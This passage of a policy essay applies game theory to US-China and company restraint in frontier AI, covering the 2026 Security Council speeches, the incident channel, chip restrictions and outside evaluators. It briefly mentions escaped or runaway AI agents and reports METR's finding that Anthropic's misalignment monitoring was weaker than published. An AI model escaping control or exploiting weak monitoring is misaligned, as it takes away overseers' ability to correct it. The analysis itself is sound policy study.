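| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
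| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains its developers. On average, restraint then scores 4p and racing scores 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint pays when:

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

A state in this position should hold back if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same comparison is 3p > 4p + (1 − p), where p is the state's confidence that its rival will hold back. This simplifies to 0 > 1, which is never true, so the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

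In the stag hunt, an international body could help without punishing anybody. Inspectors could raise each side's confidence above the threshold, and they could lower the threshold by giving early warning of cheating. If early warning let a state catch up well enough to score 1 instead of 0, the state would need only 50% confidence to hold back.

Inspection alone would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a state would cheat for gain even if it trusted its rival completely. An international body would have to change the scores, either by deducting more than one point for racing or by adding more than one point for restraint. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than two points. No international body could easily impose such a penalty on the United States or China.

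But the two rivals could punish each other if they faced the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose once a month, each would race from then on after catching the other cheating, and there is a 10% chance each month that the contest ends. Cheating then benefits the cheater only if it stays hidden for more than ten months. If the monthly chance is 30%, it must stay hidden for more than three. Inspectors who catch cheating quickly might therefore sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. The calculation leaves out any prize for winning the contest, which would make cheating more tempting.

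A state's view of the danger can also change which game it is in. If a state in the earlier prisoner's dilemma believes that any race has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster that scores 0, racing alone is worth 2.4 to it, less than the 3 from joint restraint. The state is then in a stag hunt, and needs 50% confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. The switch happens once the risk it perceives passes 25%. A scientific panel that persuaded both governments that the risk was that high might do more for cooperation than an inspectorate.

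Mutual restraint fails if even one government remains unpersuaded and prefers to race whatever the other does, because the other's best reply is then to race too. Promises don't help much either, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. Even a state that intends to race does better if its rival holds back (3 instead of 2 in the stag hunt), so it has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means it.

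### What governments said at the Security Council

The speeches of 23 September 2026 give some idea of what each government wants. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits, ABC News reported. The day before, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI.

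The United States looks like a player in a prisoner's dilemma who expects to win. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American offer to allies is cooperative in a limited sense, since they would accept it voluntarily and benefit from it. It would give them access to American technology but no say in how American companies develop it.

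China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to exclusive blocs, warning against a "clique" that forces other countries to take sides. He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI and that governments should promote open-source models. This position is multilateral in form, and it also suits China. China is the main target of the chip restrictions that such a bloc would maintain, and Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models.

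Fu's two demands support wide access more than restraint. A government cannot easily promise to limit a dangerous capability while encouraging its companies to publish model weights that nobody can take back. Xi Jinping had asked for more in July, when he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Shared rules could include limits, but he did not say what they would be.

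Britain and France wanted common rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said company heads were right to tell governments not to leave preventing disaster to them. He promised that when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, it would make the control of AI central to the group's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. France had convened the Council meeting at which Barrot made his comparison with the atom.

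The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a more useful place to negotiate than a meeting of allies. But it works by consensus, so Britain can choose the subject and still fail to get an agreement. Britain and France would also give up less than the United States and China, because their AI industries are much smaller. The same may be true of many of the 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that declared two days before the meeting that AI must stay under human control. Their support would help a deal between the United States and China spread to other countries, but it does not bring the two closer to making one.

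### The American-Chinese talks since May

The United States and China had been talking about AI safety for months, and at a summit in Beijing in May they agreed to start a new round of talks. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials thought the talks would serve Washington by giving it insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government can want that insight without wanting any limits on AI.

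In September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Discussing AI alongside trade gives the AI talks senior attention, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt them.

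The summit that followed produced the dialogue and the incident channel, but neither was set out in a jointly signed agreement. Each government published its own account, and the timetables differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council as promising it "in November". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also reported agreement on the name "super intelligence", which the Chinese text does not use.

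Berkowitz noted a larger gap than these small discrepancies. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report. Commentators compared the channel to the nuclear hotline of 1963, which rested on a signed memorandum that described the equipment. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union went further and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. An AI agreement would need similar wording, because otherwise either government could decide that an escaped agent was a private company's problem and not report it.

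A channel between governments also works only if people are willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong, and the declined call suggests this is right. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders' summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts saw some value in the working groups it set up.

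On 10 November Bessent said the American side expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to guard against misunderstandings. Two days later they were still developing their direct alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

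Meanwhile, the United States was tightening its restrictions on Chinese AI. It ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (People's Daily Online, *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026). On 16 November the commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

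Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen three days later. According to the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue. In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements and that these needed careful management.

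A day after the meeting, Bessent reported its most specific result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese account contains nothing so specific. In 2024, by contrast, both governments reported an agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is harder to interpret, because a person can be "involved" in a decision by approving a target list they had no time to read.

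By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

| Measure | Who announced it | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | Officials had discussed AI before the September summit; the Chinese account of Shenzhen records no session |
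| Incident channel | Both governments | Still in development in mid-November, with no public definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing methods | The United States, as an expectation | Neither government's account of Shenzhen records one |
| Humans in military decisions | The United States | Neither side had explained how it would work |
| Tighter chip restrictions | The United States | The commerce department had acted |

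The chip restrictions moved fastest because the United States didn't need anyone else's consent. The other measures all require two governments to agree on wording, and some require them to reveal information. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, says that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that easy deals might build trust for harder ones. Farm deals may build some trust, but they do little to assure either government that the other is not secretly training a more powerful model.

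The measures the two governments chose fit the theory fairly well. Neither gains if the other mistakes a runaway AI agent for a military attack, so a warning channel needs almost no trust. A limit on frontier development would need a great deal of trust. Bessent ruled out the idea behind such a limit when he said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips. He may be right, but American officials were similarly confident of their lead over the Soviet Union in 1946.

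### Why companies keep racing

Companies face the same choice as states, with more rivals and less time. A developer that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a competitor that does not, and its best researchers may leave to work on a stronger system elsewhere. It would bear these losses alone, while everyone, including its competitors, would benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe. Its managers can therefore sincerely believe that the industry should slow down and still decide that their own company should not.

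The money companies have already committed makes coordination harder. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes some unrelated items, but also data-centre leases of up to 30 years, on which companies must pay rent whether or not they train any models. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) puts the first four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 alone at up to about $740 billion.

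Spending on equipment gives a company a strong reason to resist a general shutdown and a weaker one to resist a cap on the largest training runs. If a company has spent $200 billion on equipment that will last five years, leaving it idle for six months would waste $20 billion. A pause in frontier training need not leave anything idle, because the same chips can serve existing models to customers or run safety experiments. The company would still have some reason to resist a cap, because its investors have paid for growth that many of them expect to come from better models.

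Shareholder pressure is at most part of the reason companies have not coordinated. Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes, so outside investors could not force them to release a model early, but the company still faced pressure from competitors.

Secrecy makes companies less willing to hold back, because they are less confident that their rivals will do the same. Companies have good reasons to hide their methods, since rivals copy them and spies steal them. They also have a less respectable reason to hide their failures, because a company that reports a dangerous incident may face lawsuits and lose customers, while a competitor that keeps quiet about the same problem avoids both. Each company sees its rivals' product launches but not their delays or abandoned projects, so it probably underestimates how careful they are.

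If AI companies agreed to pause development, they might break the law. American and European competition rules forbid rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that it had to ban its members from bidding against each other on price, because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

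Competition law is a real but narrow obstacle to coordination. Each company may pause on its own, and sharing safety research is much less legally risky than agreeing to delay a product. American law also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those companies a defence against competition suits. Companies may also jointly ask for a law that would slow all of them down. Legislation is therefore the safest way for them to coordinate, and they also have a strong interest in how strict the rules will be.

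### The companies' appeals and their conduct

Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that rival countries had cooperated on powerful technologies before, as BNN Bloomberg reported. Amodei asked governments to agree on common standards for testing models and to work out how to verify what models can do. Both wanted the world to prevent any one company or country from gaining too much of AI's power, but their companies were building stronger systems as fast as they could.

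A company can want a rule that binds everybody and still race without being hypocritical, because in a prisoner's dilemma it does better by racing until the rule exists. How the companies behave when a rule is within reach is more revealing.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a part that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

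Parts of the draft fit badly with what Amodei had asked of the UN a few weeks earlier. Common testing standards are of limited use if anyone may run the tests. "Imminent" is also a hard condition to meet, because a test usually shows that a model could help someone do something terrible, not that someone is about to. By the time a government could prove imminence, the company might already have released the model or a thief might have copied it.

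Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, since a court had already sided with it over the defence department's supply-chain label. A law that let officials block any model they disliked could easily become a political weapon. But a court could review the decision afterwards, or quickly during a temporary ban, and the government would not have to prove an imminent catastrophe first. The company may also have judged that only a mild bill could pass. Either way, the draft is evidence that a company can want regulation and still prefer rules that would rarely stop it.

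Both companies have been more open with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

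Anthropic's arrangement looks somewhat stronger on paper, at least for METR, because OpenAI can also ask its assessors to publish later. A delay matters when systems improve every few months. But OpenAI has given access to more organisations, which makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that such evaluators are willing to criticise the companies that give them access. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. METR also saw examples, left out of the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

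Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices or close, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can embarrass the company but not stop it. An organisation that works inside two rival companies could one day reassure each that the other was keeping a promise, which is much of what cooperation in a stag hunt requires. The two companies have not yet made such a promise to each other, and none of these arrangements covers a Chinese developer.

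### Binding companies before making promises abroad

Private control adds a stage to any international agreement on AI. When Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their missiles, each government owned its missiles and could order soldiers to dismantle them. A government that agreed to limit frontier AI would be making a promise on behalf of companies it does not own. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of diplomacy a two-level game, because negotiators need a deal acceptable both to the other side and to the people at home who can block it.

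The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long a country can take to apply a treaty to its own companies. The United States ratified it in April 1997. Although the chemical industry supported the treaty, Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998, and inspectors did not visit the country's commercial chemical plants until 2000. In 2008, the Supreme Court confirmed that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes such a law, so a president could sign an AI agreement and be unable to make a company obey it.

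The American government has strong powers over exports, as its restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. Its legal power to stop a company from training a model at home is less clear. The leaked Anthropic draft would not have settled the matter, because a company could exceed an agreed limit on compute without creating an imminent catastrophe. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask whether an American promise could survive a lawsuit, a lobbying campaign and the next election.

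American negotiators would have the opposite worry about China. The Chinese government can give its companies orders with much less resistance from courts or voters, so it could probably keep a promise if it wanted to. But without independent courts and a free press, it could also more easily break the promise in secret, with the help of a company afraid to refuse.

Private control arguably makes coordination easier. A few companies do most of the frontier work, and nearly all of them answer to one of two governments. Governments routinely fine companies and imprison their managers, penalties that nobody can impose on a great power.

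The stag hunt gives this reply some support. Suppose five developers face the scores in the second table, and one developer that races is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. If their choices are independent, each developer must be a little over 90% confident in each of the other four to be 67% confident that all four will hold back. If two governments instead require all five to hold back by law, the companies no longer have to trust each other or form a secret cartel, and each government needs only 67% confidence in the other. National law cannot remove the rivalry between the two states, but it can reduce the number of relationships that depend on trust to one.

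The limits on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are also a precedent. A small number of companies made most of these chemicals, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 DuPont publicly supported an international limit, partly because it expected American rules anyway and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year. Frontier developers have a similar reason to prefer rules that also bind their foreign rivals.

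DuPont, however, was working on substitutes it could sell, which made the limit much easier to accept. AI companies could likewise keep selling systems below a limit, and those systems already bring in a great deal of money. But nobody expected the winner of a race in refrigerants to gain power over other states. AI companies also know that a government may be reluctant to restrict companies it relies on for economic growth and military strength.

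The reply also depends on there being few developers. If the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, governments will have to control thousands of organisations, including some in countries that never joined an agreement. Aguirre wants every country to start immediately with national licences, liability for companies and their executives, a halt to AI that improves itself, and a ban from its market on companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country without a frontier developer could ban foreign companies without waiting for the United States or China to act. The threat of a ban would influence companies if it came from the European Union, but a small state would have very little influence because it needs the companies' products more than they need its customers.

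The small number of companies is a temporary advantage, and only a government that wants to restrain them can use it. Even without an agreement with China, Congress could give the American government the legal power to stop a training run. The United States would not have to use this power, and having it would make an American offer of mutual restraint easier to believe.
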